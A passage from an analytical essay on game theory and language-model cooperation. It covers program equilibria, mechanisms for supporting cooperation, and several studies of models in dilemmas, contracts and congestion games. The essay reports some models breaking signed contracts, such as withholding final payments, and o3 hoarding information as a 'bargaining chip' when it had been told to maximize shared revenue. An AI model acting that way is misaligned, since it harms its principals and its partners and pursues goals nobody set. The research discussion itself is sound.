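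The programs do what Gauthier's constrained maximizers do, but they read the other player's code instead of guessing its disposition. In Gauthier's terms, *p* is 1 and *q* is 0, so the disposition is advantageous even when few others have it. But Tennenholtz also proved that programs can support a wide range of other outcomes, as long as each player gets at least what they could guarantee themselves, which is 1 in the base game. In one program equilibrium, one player always cooperates and the other cooperates half the time, which gives them 1.5 and 4 respectively. Mutual defection is also a program equilibrium, so players who can read each other's code still have to settle on which equilibrium to play.

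Comparing texts is also fragile. If two programmers both want to cooperate but one leaves an extra blank line, their programs will defect against each other. The programmers would have to agree on the exact text beforehand, which strangers can't easily do.

Mihály Bárász, Paul Christiano and colleagues showed in 2014 how programs can cooperate without having identical code. Their program, FairBot, searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects if it doesn't. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each must first prove that the other will. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic which says that if a formal system can prove that a statement is true if provable, it can prove the statement itself. Here the statement is that both FairBots cooperate. If it were provable, each FairBot would find the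 proof and cooperate, which would make the statement true. The system can prove this, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that both cooperate, and both FairBots find that proof and cooperate.

FairBot also cooperates with unconditional cooperators, as Gauthier's agent does. Bárász and colleagues designed another program, PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that its opponent would defect against an unconditional defector. An unconditional cooperator fails that test, so PrudentBot exploits it, much as Danielson's reciprocal cooperator does.

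A program can also run the other program instead of proving things about it. To avoid an endless loop, Caspar Oesterheld proposed in 2019 that a program should cooperate with some small probability, and otherwise simulate the other program and copy its move. Suppose the probability is 5 per cent. When two such programs meet, each simulation may start another, but the chain stops after about 20 steps on average. It always stops with a program that cooperates, and each program before it copies that move. Against such a program, an unconditional defector would get 5 in one game in twenty and 1 in the rest, an average of 1.2. It would get 3 by cooperating.

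These programs can cooperate with partners whose code looks quite different from theirs, which exact matching can't do, but they still need access to that code. A language model's choices come from billions of learned numbers and a prompt that its owner may keep secret. Those numbers are poorly suited to short proofs. Simulation is more practical, but the partner would need the model, the prompt and some assurance that the simulated agent is the one it will meet.

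### Similarity as a signal

In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2023), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues study agents that can't read each other's code and see only a single number measuring how different they are from each other. An agent might cooperate if the number is below some threshold and defect otherwise. If it changed its rule to defect more often, the number would rise and it would lose its partner's cooperation. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a suitable measure allows the same cooperative outcomes as full access to the code.

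They also trained small neural networks to play such games. The networks learned to cooperate when the researchers first trained them to cooperate with copies of themselves and to defect against random opponents. Without that preparation, the networks tended to learn to defect.

Although this resembles superrational reasoning, the agents need not treat their own choices as evidence about anyone else's. Each picks a rule that is a best reply to the other's rule, and the rules respond to a measurement of how similar the agents are. The measurement is the weak point. If two agents share almost all their code but one has an added line that makes it defect, they would be rated nearly identical by a measure based on shared code. The measure has to reflect the differences that affect how the agents treat each other.

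### Repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts

Most agents today can't inspect one another, but the people who set up their encounters can give them other grounds for conditional cooperation. Tewolde and colleagues compared four ways of doing so:

- With repetition, the same players meet again and remember earlier rounds.
- With reputation, partners change each round, but players see a record of what their new partner did before.
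- A mediator is a third party that makes moves for the players who delegate to it, under rules that everyone knows in advance.
- A contract sets payments between the players that depend on their moves.

They prove that each mechanism can support an outcome that every player prefers to an equilibrium of the original game and from which no player gains by deviating at any stage. For repetition and reputation, this requires a high enough chance of another round, and reputation also requires a full enough record.

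The proof uses a threat. Everyone plays their part in the better outcome, and if anyone deviates, everyone reverts to the worse equilibrium. Suppose each round of the base game is followed by another with probability *δ*. A player who keeps cooperating expects a total of 3/(1 − *δ*). A player who defects gets 5 now and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*). Cooperating is at least as good when *δ* is 1/2 or more.

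A mediator can support cooperation in a single round. Suppose it cooperates for both players if both delegate, and defects for a player who delegates alone. Against a player who delegates, delegating then yields 3, while defecting yields 1. Against anyone else, the two yield the same payoff, so delegating weakly dominates defecting. A contract could instead require a lone defector to pay the cooperator 2.5. The defector would then get 2.5 instead of 5, and the cooperator 2.5 instead of 0, so cooperating would strictly dominate defecting.

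None of this guarantees cooperation. Everyone defecting throughout, and turning down any contract, remains an equilibrium in all the modified dilemmas.

Tewolde and colleagues tested how six language model agents use these mechanisms: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash both with and without reasoning. The researchers told each agent to maximize its own points. The agents played the prisoner's dilemma, the traveler's dilemma, a trust game and a public goods game in every possible combination, three times each, and made more than 50,000 decisions. Repeated games had an 80 per cent chance of another round, and agents saw the last three rounds. For mediators and contracts, every agent proposed a design and voted on the proposals.

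In the table below, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation of a population in which people keep switching to the models that earn more.

| Mechanism | Average score | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | not tested |
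| Reputation, with records of earlier partners | 0.23 | not tested |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Without a mechanism to support cooperation, all the models except the older GPT-4o almost always defected, and selection drove out the cooperative ones. With repetition, mediators or contracts, selection favored cooperation, because models that could sustain it earned more. Most of the agents' stated reasons referred to their own payoffs, so they could cooperate without becoming kinder. But because the simulated users could choose only among the six tested agents, the result doesn't show that cooperation would survive a new agent built to exploit these mechanisms.

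Contracts worked well partly because a group needs only one good proposal. In the public goods game, 94 per cent of the proposed contracts would have made contributing at least weakly dominant. Mediators did less well at first because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often did not delegate to the mediator that won the vote.

Reputation is the closest of the four to Gauthier's original problem, because strangers have to judge each other from what they can see, and it worked worst. The agents punished defectors, defecting against them 80 to 100 per cent of the time, but they were less likely to cooperate with a partner who had cooperated in the last round than with one who had no record. Giving them more information about the partner's earlier partners lowered the score further, although in the theorem agents need that information to work out who deserved punishment. The models were better at responding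 to incentives in a written contract than at building trust from a partner's history.

### Agreements that nobody enforces

In the contract mechanism, the payments took effect automatically. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) studied agreements that the agents had to carry out themselves. A customer and a supplier negotiate a catering contract, and over eleven weeks the customer decides how much to pay and the supplier how much to deliver. They can't renegotiate, and no court will punish a breach. The models were Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, each told to maximize its own utility.

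To test how the models keep agreements separately from how they negotiate them, Sajja and colleagues also gave them 180 ready-made contracts with rule-based partners. One partner was a conditional complier, which keeps the contract until it sees a breach and then stops dealing. As a customer, GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most, 366 on average, while a conditional complier in the same position earned 344. But GPT-5.6 Sol broke the contract without provocation in 90 per cent of games, typically by withholding the final payment after all the food had arrived.

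Among suppliers, GPT-5.6 Sol again earned the most (54.7) and broke 29 per cent of its contracts without provocation. Claude Opus 5 earned 53.9 and broke 42 per cent. Both earned more than the conditional complier (49.0). However, breaking contracts wasn't always profitable. Gemini 3.6 Flash broke 16 per cent and earned only 40.7.

Breaches were about as common when the terms were easy, so they don't seem to come mainly from contracts that were too hard to keep. An analysis of the models' reasoning classed 94 per cent of the customers' breaches as deliberate, but only 56 per cent of the suppliers'. The models were much better at protecting themselves, retaliating in at least 89 per cent of games in which the partner broke the contract first, though Claude Opus 5 lost about 20 as a supplier before it stopped delivering.

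Telling the models not to break contracts, or that they would deal with the same partner again, reduced breaches to between 3 and 13 per cent. It also lowered their earnings, and the suppliers earned much less than the conditional complier. The models could mostly keep agreements when given a reason, but the instruction to maximize utility did not lead them to.

Sajja and colleagues argue that keeping an agreement can be rational even if the parties will never deal again, provided the agent is capable of "resolute choice", which means picking a complete plan in advance and sticking to it even when abandoning it would bring a higher payoff. Suppose that having no agreement is worth 1 to each party, a kept agreement is worth 3 to each, and a complete breach gives the cheat 5 and the victim 0. If the other party can see which plan the agent has chosen, it will refuse to deal with a cheat, so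 a plan to cheat yields 1 and a plan to comply yields 3.

This is Gauthier's argument with its assumption about transparency made explicit, and Sajja and colleagues acknowledge the connection. They add that if the other party might cheat too, the best plan is to comply only as long as the other does. They also show that the argument doesn't rule out small breaches at the end of a deal. Suppose the agent plans to withhold only a small final payment, which would leave it with 3.5 and its partner with 2.5. The partner still prefers this to having no deal, so it would sign even if it knew the plan. It also can't retaliate afterwards, because it has already delivered everything. A resolute agent therefore has no reason to rule out such a breach, and GPT-5.6 Sol withheld payments at just that point.

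### Rivals to the Nash standard or applications of it

Binmore could accept most of these results without changing his mind about the base game. In a program equilibrium, each program is a best reply to the other. Repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts all support cooperation by changing what a player loses by defecting. In each case, cooperation meets the Nash standard in a game with more options or more rounds, but still fails it in the original game. Kuhn (2016) reports in *Gauthier and the Prisoner's Dilemma* that authorities on game theory have disputed whether the prisoner's dilemma is an appropriate tool for thinking about moral theory.

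Gauthier's claim about the act is that Alice should cooperate even after Bob's choice is fixed, when she could still defect and get 5. Under the Nash standard, she should defect. Resolute choice conflicts with the Nash standard at the same point. The disagreement disappears if Alice has no choice left to make. A player who has submitted a program can't change the program's move after seeing the other player's, so the only decision to judge is which program to submit.

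Although an AI agent is software, a language model that reasons afresh at every step is more like Alice than like a submitted program. The customers who withheld their last payment had agreed to pay it, but decided again when it came due. Such an agent's cooperation is a best reply only if something binds its later decision, such as automatic payment or a partner it will meet again.

The Nash standard also doesn't require anyone to become a conditional cooperator, because two programs that always defect are best replies to each other, just as two conditional cooperators are. Someone choosing an agent to act for them would therefore need to know which kinds of agent it was likely to meet. A conditional cooperator that knows nothing about its partner has no grounds for expecting cooperation, so it defects, as a best-replier would.

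## What language models do in one-shot dilemmas and how each standard judges it

In most experiments, a language model gets almost no information about the other player. Tewolde and colleagues called the opponent "another player" and gave no hint whether it was a person, a different model or a copy of the same one. They labelled the actions A0 and A1 and listed the points for every outcome. The model gave a probability for each action, and the researchers used those probabilities to draw one at random.

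Without a mechanism to support cooperation, five of the six agents almost always defected. The sixth, GPT-4o, cooperated about half the time, but only about a fifth of the time in the public goods game. Average payoffs therefore stayed close to what they would be if every agent defected.

| Game | If all defect | If all cooperate | Agents' average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 2 | 1.10 |
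| Public goods, three players | 1 | 1.5 | 1.02 |
| Traveler's dilemma | 2 | 5 | 2.19 |
| Trust game | 4 | 10 | 4.56 |

Gemini 3 Flash defected even when it had to answer without reasoning. When it could reason, a few of its responses mentioned trust or the group's welfare, but no other model's responses did.

By the Nash standard, defecting was correct in the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, where it is dominant, and defensible in the other two games. The superrational standard gives the same answer unless the model had reason to expect the other player's choice to match its own. If the two choices match with probability *r*, cooperating in this version of the prisoner's dilemma yields 2*r* on average and defecting yields 3 − 2*r*, so cooperating is better only if *r* is above 3/4. Some of the games paired a model with itself, but the model had no way of knowing that. A conditional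 cooperator would also have defected, because it lacked information about its partner.

That leaves the Kantian standard, which Roemer himself advises using only where there are grounds for trust. The researchers had told the model to maximize its own points, so a critic who faults it for defecting, or for not caring about the other player, is applying a standard that nobody gave it.

GPT-4o's cooperation is harder to defend than the others' defection. In some transcripts, it identified a dominant action but randomized anyway to "stay unpredictable". None of the standards recommends randomizing in this prisoner's dilemma. If both players cooperate with probability *p*, each expects 1 + *p* points, so Kantian players would always cooperate, as would superrational players who expect a match. A player choosing the best reply would always defect. GPT-4o averaged 0.72 points, though it could have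 guaranteed itself at least 1 by defecting.

Tewolde and colleagues also ran a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. If both hunt the stag, neither gains by switching, so dominance can't justify choosing the hare. The agents averaged 3.7 points, but would have earned 5 each by hunting the stag together. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 especially often failed to choose the stag. Choosing the hare looks more like a mistake than defecting in the prisoner's dilemma does, although it may still be wise for a hunter who doubts that the other will choose the stag.

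### Cooperation when nobody sets a goal

Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, did not give their models a goal. In their public goods game, they told each model it was in a study with three other participants. Everyone had 100 points and could either keep them or put them all into a project that doubled the contributions and split them evenly. A contributor got back only 50 of their own 100 points, so keeping them was the dominant choice, but everyone ended with 200 if all contributed and 100 if nobody did.

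GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly. Li and Shirado then made it write out its reasoning in a set number of steps. Cooperation fell by about 60 per cent with five or six steps. With fifteen steps, GPT-4o contributed in 33 per cent of trials. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and respond again cut cooperation by 58 per cent.

GPT-4o chose its own reasoning steps. In one trial with five steps, the last was to consider uncertainty and ensure self-interest, although nobody had asked it to be self-interested. Longer reasoning may have helped the model understand that keeping the points gives it a higher payoff, or it may have changed the model's goals so that the higher payoff became decisive. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

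Li and Shirado also compared ordinary models with reasoning models from the same developers. The table shows how many times each model cooperated in 100 trials.

| Ordinary model / reasoning model | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o / o1 | 95 / 16 | 96 / 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash Thinking | 96 / 3 | 100 / 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 / DeepSeek-R1 | 3 / 0 | 23 / 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet / with extended thinking | 100 / 96 | 99 / 93 |

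The reasoning model cooperated less in every pair, but the size of the drop varied widely. Claude still cooperated more than 90 per cent of the time with reasoning, so reasoning doesn't always lead to defection. DeepSeek-V3 mostly defected even without reasoning.

Li and Shirado's prisoner's dilemma has the same payoffs as the one in *CoopEval*, multiplied by 100, but GPT-4o cooperated 95 per cent of the time in their study and only about half the time in *CoopEval*. The instruction in *CoopEval* to maximize its own points may explain some of the difference. Tewolde and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to think step by step, which Li and Shirado's evidence suggests lowers cooperation on its own.

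Defection in these games doesn't show that a model is indifferent to others. In the dictator game, one player has 100 points and decides how many to give to a passive partner who has none. DeepSeek-V3 gave away 49 points on average, yet it cooperated in only 3 of 100 prisoner's dilemmas. Suppose it valued each of its partner's points at *w* times one of its own. Giving points away one for one makes sense only if *w* is at least 1, while cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma, where the partner receives two points for each one given, makes sense whenever *w* is above 1/2. No fixed value of *w* explains both choices. A dislike of unequal outcomes might explain them. The dictator game starts at 100 and 0, so giving reduces the gap, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma both players start with 100 and remain equal if both keep their points.

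We can't apply the Nash standard to these results without first deciding what goals the models had. If o1's goal was to maximize its own points, it was right to keep them. If GPT-4o's goal gave each point going to the others more than a third of the weight of one of its own, it was right to contribute, since it gave up 50 points to bring them 150. So the study is best read as evidence of the goals models adopt when nobody sets one, which matters for alignment but doesn't show whether they choose well. The game also wasn't strictly one-shot, because the prompt described "future interaction" as uncertain, which gives a cautious player some reason to cooperate.

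### Evidence from repeated games

Two other studies often come up in discussions of whether models defect, but both used repeated games. Affonso compared 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. Most games lasted ten rounds, and the models knew the number of rounds in advance. The models were similar in games of competition and coordination, with success rates between 62 and 85 per cent in the coordination games. But their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6.

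Cooperation rates fell in newer versions of OpenAI's small models, from 50.3 per cent for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano, but rose in newer versions of Google's Flash models, from 8.3 per cent for Gemini 2.0 to 56.8 per cent for Gemini 3.

The two extremes come from different experimental designs. GPT-5 Nano played other language models as well as fixed strategies, while Claude Opus 4.6 played only fixed strategies. The two models clearly differ, but the size of the gap depends partly on their opponents. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8 per cent of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5 per cent after its opponent had defected. At those rates, it would cooperate about 84 per cent of the time with an opponent that cooperated in 90 per cent of rounds, but only about 31 per cent with one that cooperated in 30 per cent. GPT-5 Nano's rates were 2.1 and 1.0 per cent, so it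 would have defected against almost any opponent.

Steady defection doesn't show skill in a repeated game either. One of the fixed strategies was tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's last move. Under the base game's payoffs, a player who defects against it in all ten rounds gets 5 + 9 × 1 = 14, and a player who always cooperates gets 30. The best reply is to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the last, which yields 9 × 3 + 5 = 32. Gemini 3 Pro played somewhat like this, cooperating more than half the time through round nine and never in round ten. GPT-5 Nano's play is the best reply to an opponent that always defects, but a very poor one to tit-for-tat.

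The last round is the closest to a one-shot game, because nobody can retaliate afterwards. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 cooperated about 57 per cent of the time in that round, compared with 10 to 20 per cent for people. Cooperating was a mistake by the Nash standard if their only goal was to score points, but Affonso's sample prompt lists the points without setting a goal. The models had also seen nine rounds of their opponent's play, which could give a conditional cooperator or one of Roemer's Kantians good reason to keep cooperating. Affonso suggests that the Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, but concedes that they may not have worked backwards from the final round.

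The other study, *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), had seven agents play a public goods game for 15 rounds. Each agent had 20 tokens per round, and the game multiplied the pot by 1.6. In every round, each agent joined either a group that allowed sanctions or one that didn't. All agents had another 20 tokens, which those in the group with sanctions could spend to reward or punish one another. Each token added 1 to another agent's payoff as a reward or subtracted 3 as a punishment.

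Sanctions can make contributing the best reply. Suppose all seven agents join the group with sanctions. An agent who contributes 20 tokens gets about 4.6 back from the pot, so it loses 15.4 by contributing. If each of the other six would spend one token punishing a free-rider, the free-rider would lose 18. A model that contributed nothing could therefore simply be misjudging its own interest.

Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, GPT-4o 13.7 and the reasoning model o1-mini 5.4. But o3-mini, another reasoning model, contributed more at higher reasoning settings, giving 9.3 tokens at low, 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high, although the figure for high comes from a single run.

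Larger contributions didn't always leave the group better off. At the high setting, o3-mini earned 37 tokens a round, less than the 40 it would have earned if everyone had contributed nothing. Contributions at that level should have yielded about 47.5 tokens, so punishment must have destroyed the difference. GPT-4o earned the most, at 48.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also set no goal, but they showed each agent its cumulative payoff and its rank in earlier rounds, and told it to reason deeply about "the best strategy". A model could fairly take this as an instruction to collect tokens. In a sample of its reasoning, o1-mini wrote that contributing nothing "allows me to maximize my own payoff". In its own sample, Llama also mentioned its payoff, but argued that contributing might bring it rewards from the others. The two models may have had much the same goal but expected different responses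 from the other agents.

### What the models knew

The table sets out what the researchers told the models in each study.

| Study | Goal | Other players | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tewolde and colleagues | Maximize own total points | "Another player" | One round |
| Li and Shirado | None | Other participants in a study | One round, with the future "uncertain" |
| Affonso | None in the sample prompt | "Another player" | Usually ten rounds, announced |
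| Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues | None, but payoffs and ranks on display | Other participants, with new labels each round | Fifteen rounds |

In all four studies, the payoffs were points or tokens that bought nothing, and no person stood to gain or lose them. A model might act differently as a buyer's agent, when free-riding could hurt someone and cooperating could lose the client's money. A model that gives its points away in these games may do so out of generosity or because the points are worthless.

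Changing only the instruction can reverse the verdict on a model that defects. If the model in the base game were instructed to maximize both players' combined points, cooperating would be its dominant strategy, and by defecting it would fail at its task.

### When helping costs nothing

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) removed the dilemma. Ten agents running on the same model worked for a fictional company over 20 rounds. Each agent always had two tasks, and each task required four pieces of information, most of which other agents held. In every round, agents could request information, send it and submit finished tasks as often as they liked. An agent lost nothing by sending a piece of information, and it kept a copy. A finished task earned $10,000 for the agent who submitted it, but the researchers told every agent to maximize the whole system's revenue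 and to cooperate with the others.

A simple program that always promptly asked, sent and submitted finished 204 tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro finished 79 per cent as many, Claude Sonnet 4 finished 65 per cent and OpenAI's o3-mini finished 50 per cent. OpenAI's o3 finished only 17 per cent as many, although it is a stronger model than o3-mini.

Yadav and colleagues automated one half of the exchange at a time to find out whether the agents were unwilling or incompetent. Automating the replies tests competence, because an agent only has to ask for information and submit its tasks. Automating the requests tests cooperation, because the agent still has to decide whether to send what others need. The figures are percentages of the simple program's total.

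| Model | Nothing automated | Automatic answers | Automatic requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17 | 95 | 15 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 92 | 17 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 89 | 99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31 | 26 | 86 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash did well when it mainly had to help others and badly when it had to organize its own requests. o3 showed the reverse pattern, doing the work almost perfectly when information arrived automatically but often failing to pass information on.

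The agents' private notes support this reading. About 39 per cent of o3's notes contained language about withholding or bargaining, and in one of them o3 called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote no such notes. A bonus of $1,000 for each piece of information sent nearly tripled o3's output, from 34 tasks to 100, which suggests that o3 had been giving weight to its own revenue. Spelling out the best procedure had a smaller effect, raising output by 83 per cent.

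These agents had instructions to maximize the total. With that goal, sending information is the best reply, and the Kantian and superrational standards recommend it too. Withholding information, as a selfish agent might in the hope of trading it, was misaligned in the sense used here because it served a goal that the people responsible had not set and would not endorse.

The evidence that o3-mini is unwilling is weaker. Yadav and colleagues classify it that way because it did so badly with automatic requests. But in the ordinary runs it answered 95 per cent of requests truthfully, and only 0.1 per cent of its notes contained such language. It may have done badly just because it received more automatic requests than it could handle.

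### When defecting means breaking a promise

MoralSim, a test by Backmann and colleagues, restores the temptation to defect and adds a moral reason against it. In the business-partner scenario, a model that holds back earnings also breaks a signed contract. No model in the study acted morally throughout.

Criticizing a model for defecting here doesn't require the Kantian or superrational standard, only the belief that people should keep the contracts they sign. That obligation matters, and a decision to defect based only on the profits leaves it out.

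Comparing a model's contributions with and without a contract shows whether signing one makes it contribute more. If it contributes equally little in both versions of the game, it is giving the promise no weight. The "morality score" alone doesn't reveal this, because a low score in the neutral version, which has no contract, doesn't mean the model broke a promise.

Backmann and colleagues set no goal, so a model that broke the contract didn't have the excuse of being told to maximize profits. The catering agents in the previous section were told to maximize their own utility, although it is doubtful that this permitted them to cheat.

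### What a test must specify

To tell misaligned defection from correct defection, a test has to settle the following:

- **The goal.** The model should know whose payoff it is to maximize, or that the choice of goal is its own and is part of what the researchers are studying.
- **The payoffs.** It should be clear who gains and loses them, and whether they cover everything that matters, including any promise.
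- **The other player.** The model should know whether it faces a person, another model or a copy, and what that player knows about it.
- **The horizon.** If the game is one-shot, the model should know that no later round, reputation or punishment will follow.
- **Understanding.** The researchers should check that the model can work out the payoffs, for example by asking what each player gets in every outcome.
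- **The standard.** The researchers should decide before scoring which choice counts as right, and why.

A single game can't show which decision procedure a model uses, because different procedures often lead to the same choice. Testing the model on four versions of the base game would distinguish the main procedures.

| Version | Nash | Superrational | Kantian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own points, unknown stranger | Defect | Defect, unless a match is likely | Cooperate |
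| Own points, exact copy | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| Own points, known defector | Defect | Defect | Cooperate |
| Combined points, unknown stranger | Cooperate | Cooperate | Cooperate |

A best-replier cooperates only in the fourth version, a superrational player always cooperates in the second and fourth, and a Kantian who applies the question to everyone cooperates in all four. Defecting in the fourth version is therefore wrong by every standard. If a model does so, the check on understanding would show whether it was confused or was pursuing some other goal. Defecting in any of the other three is misaligned only if the people responsible for the model, or those it acts for, would reject the rule behind it.

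*CoopEval* matches the first version. It specifies the goal and the horizon, and the transcripts show that models such as Gemini 3 Flash understood the payoffs. The five agents that defected did what the researchers had told them to do, so the results are evidence that the models follow instructions and calculate correctly. They don't show what the models would do for a client or against a known copy.

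Li and Shirado don't specify a goal or a fixed number of rounds, so their results can't show that o1 chose wrongly or that GPT-4o chose well. The results do show that models from different developers adopt different goals by default and that reasoning tends to make their choices more selfish. In the studies by Affonso and by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, a model's choices also depend on what it expects in later rounds, so a low cooperation rate could come from selfish goals, poor planning or distrust.

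MoralSim tests models with and without a moral reason, but a model could infer an unstated goal from the descriptions of profits. The study by Yadav and colleagues is the closest to the fourth version. Its evidence against o3 is the strongest in this group because it specifies the goal, lets the model help without sacrificing anything and tests competence separately. But the study doesn't involve a social dilemma, so it can't show what o3 would do if helping required a sacrifice.

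## Whether copies of a model really choose alike

The superrational argument works only if one agent's choice is evidence about another's, and copies of one AI model seem most likely to meet this condition. GPT-4o cooperated in 95 of Li and Shirado's 100 prisoner's dilemmas. At that rate, two separate runs would match about 90 per cent of the time, well above the 5/7 threshold, even if neither run's choice was evidence about the other's.

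### Agreement and dependence

Let *p* be the chance that the other player cooperates given that one cooperates oneself, and *q* the chance that the other cooperates given that one defects. In these terms, the earlier condition for cooperating in the base game compares the average payoffs from cooperating and from defecting:

3*p* > 1 + 4*q*.

Two agents that each cooperate 90 per cent of the time, independently, both cooperate in 81 per cent of games and both defect in 1 per cent, so their choices match in 82 per cent. But because the choices are independent, *p* and *q* are both 90 per cent, and each agent would do better to defect. The same is true whenever *p* and *q* are equal. A superrational player has no reason to cooperate, however cooperative the other player is, unless its own choice changes what it should expect the other to do.

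As with the Scottish and English players, the answer changes if a model is uncertain how often it cooperates. Suppose it assigns equal probabilities to its copies cooperating 90 per cent of the time and 10 per cent of the time.

| What the model knows | *p* | *q* | Choices match | Cooperating pays | Defecting pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies cooperate 90% of the time | 90% | 90% | 82% | 2.70 | 4.60 |
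| Either 90% or 10%, equally likely | 82% | 18% | 82% | 2.46 | 1.72 |

Both rows can describe the same two copies, depending on how much the model knows before it chooses.

A language model turns a prompt into probabilities and draws its answer at random from them. Two copies with the same prompt have the same probabilities but make separate draws, so their answers can differ. A setting called temperature controls how random the draws are. If the prompt fully determined a model's output, copies with the same prompt would always match.

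In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 16 models and 301 people open questions, such as to name any city in the world. They defined the agreement rate as the chance that two independent answers match, so it captures shared habits and can't detect dependence between answers.

| | No reward for matching or differing | Reward for matching | Reward for differing |
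|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of a model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Any pair of models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

Copies were good at choosing the same answer but poor at choosing different ones. Raising the temperature lowered agreement in all three conditions, which helped when the models needed to differ and hurt when they needed to match. Telling a model that it faced an identical copy helped with both tasks, but only by about 2 percentage points.

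### Fifty agents on two roads

Agents with similar habits can do badly when they need to do different things. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini choose between two identical roads to work in each of 60 rounds. A road carrying *n* of the 50 agents took 20 + 80*n*/50 minutes, so the trip took everyone 60 minutes if they split evenly and 100 if they all chose the same road. Each agent saw its own last five journeys and, in most conditions, a daily traffic broadcast. The researchers prompted the agents to consider how other drivers might react to the same information.

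| Broadcast | Average travel time (minutes) |
|---|---|
| None | 96 |
| Yesterday's times on both roads | 71 |
| Tip naming yesterday's less crowded road | 64 |
| The same tip, plus a warning | 95 |

The one-sentence warning told agents that many drivers would probably follow the tip and might congest the recommended road. With it, about 96 per cent of the agents crowded onto one of the two roads and stayed there. Ezaki and colleagues continued the ten warned runs to round 100, and the crowding persisted in all of them. Without any broadcast, the average was just as bad, but because almost every agent changed roads every morning, so the crowd moved back and forth between them.

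In one run with the warning, the agents mentioned other drivers switching or crowding in 89 per cent of their stated reasons. If those reasons are a fair guide, each agent predicted the others would follow the tip, so it stayed put. Like Scott Buresh in Hofstadter's game, it failed to consider that the others had read the same warning and would reason the same way.

The pile-up can happen even if the agents choose independently. In groups of 20 with the warning, 98 of 100 agents followed the tip in fewer than a tenth of the rounds, and they varied about as much as identical agents choosing independently would. Like the two agents who each cooperate 90 per cent of the time, they matched because they had the same strong tendency.

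Other models shifted in the same direction, but less. The warning added about 3 minutes for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 5 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. GPT-5.4 mini did better when it could reason, averaging 70 to 75 minutes with the warning. But GPT-6 Luna at its default reasoning setting crowded onto one road even when it received only the tip, and averaged 92 minutes. Ezaki and colleagues also found that warning only some agents helped. When 5 of 20 agents got the warning and the rest got yesterday's times, the average was 65 minutes.

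### People on the same roads

Twelve groups of 20 people averaged about 62 minutes, whether they saw yesterday's times or the tip with the warning. They followed the tip about half the time on average, but individuals kept to their own habits. Some mostly took the recommended road and others mostly avoided it, which may be how the groups stayed balanced.

Ezaki and colleagues then mixed people and GPT agents in 24 groups of 20 and gave every group the tip and the warning. The people knew that some players were AI systems but not how many.

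| Agents in the group | People's average (minutes) | Agents' average (minutes) | Group average (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61.3 | 61.2 | 61.3 |
| 10 | 57.2 | 66.5 | 61.9 |
| 15 | 43.5 | 80.2 | 71.0 |

The agents kept avoiding the recommended road, and people increasingly took it. With 15 agents in the group, people chose it 91 per cent of the time. A client who had let such an agent pick the route would have spent nearly twice as long on the road as the people who chose for themselves. The researchers first filled the groups that needed more people, so differences between early and late recruits may explain some of the pattern.

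### Universalizing a coin flip

The two-road game is a useful test of the standards even though it isn't a social dilemma. Which road is faster depends on what the other agents do. When 47 agents take one road and 3 take the other, the crowded road takes 95.2 minutes. An agent that switched alone would be the fourth on the other road and would need only 26.4 minutes. It would save about 69 minutes, so this split fails the Nash standard badly.

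Universalizing a single action also fails. If everyone takes the same road, the journey takes 100 minutes whichever road it is, so the Kantian question leads to a tie between the two worst available results.

The answer changes if agents may universalize a coin flip. An agent that flips a coin can expect to share its road with half of the other 49, making 25.5 cars including its own, and

20 + 80 × 25.5/50 = 60.8 minutes.

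No other common probability does better than a coin flip, so the best common rule is random, as in the Platonia dilemma. The coin flip also meets the Nash standard, because both roads have the same expected time when everyone else flips.

A conditional rule could do slightly better still. Each agent's prompt gave it a number, so "odd numbers take the first road, even numbers the second" would split the group evenly and bring the time down to 60 minutes. Unlike with the coin flip, though, the agents would all have to settle on the same version of the rule, because the reverse assignment is just as good.

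### Nine jobs and eight places

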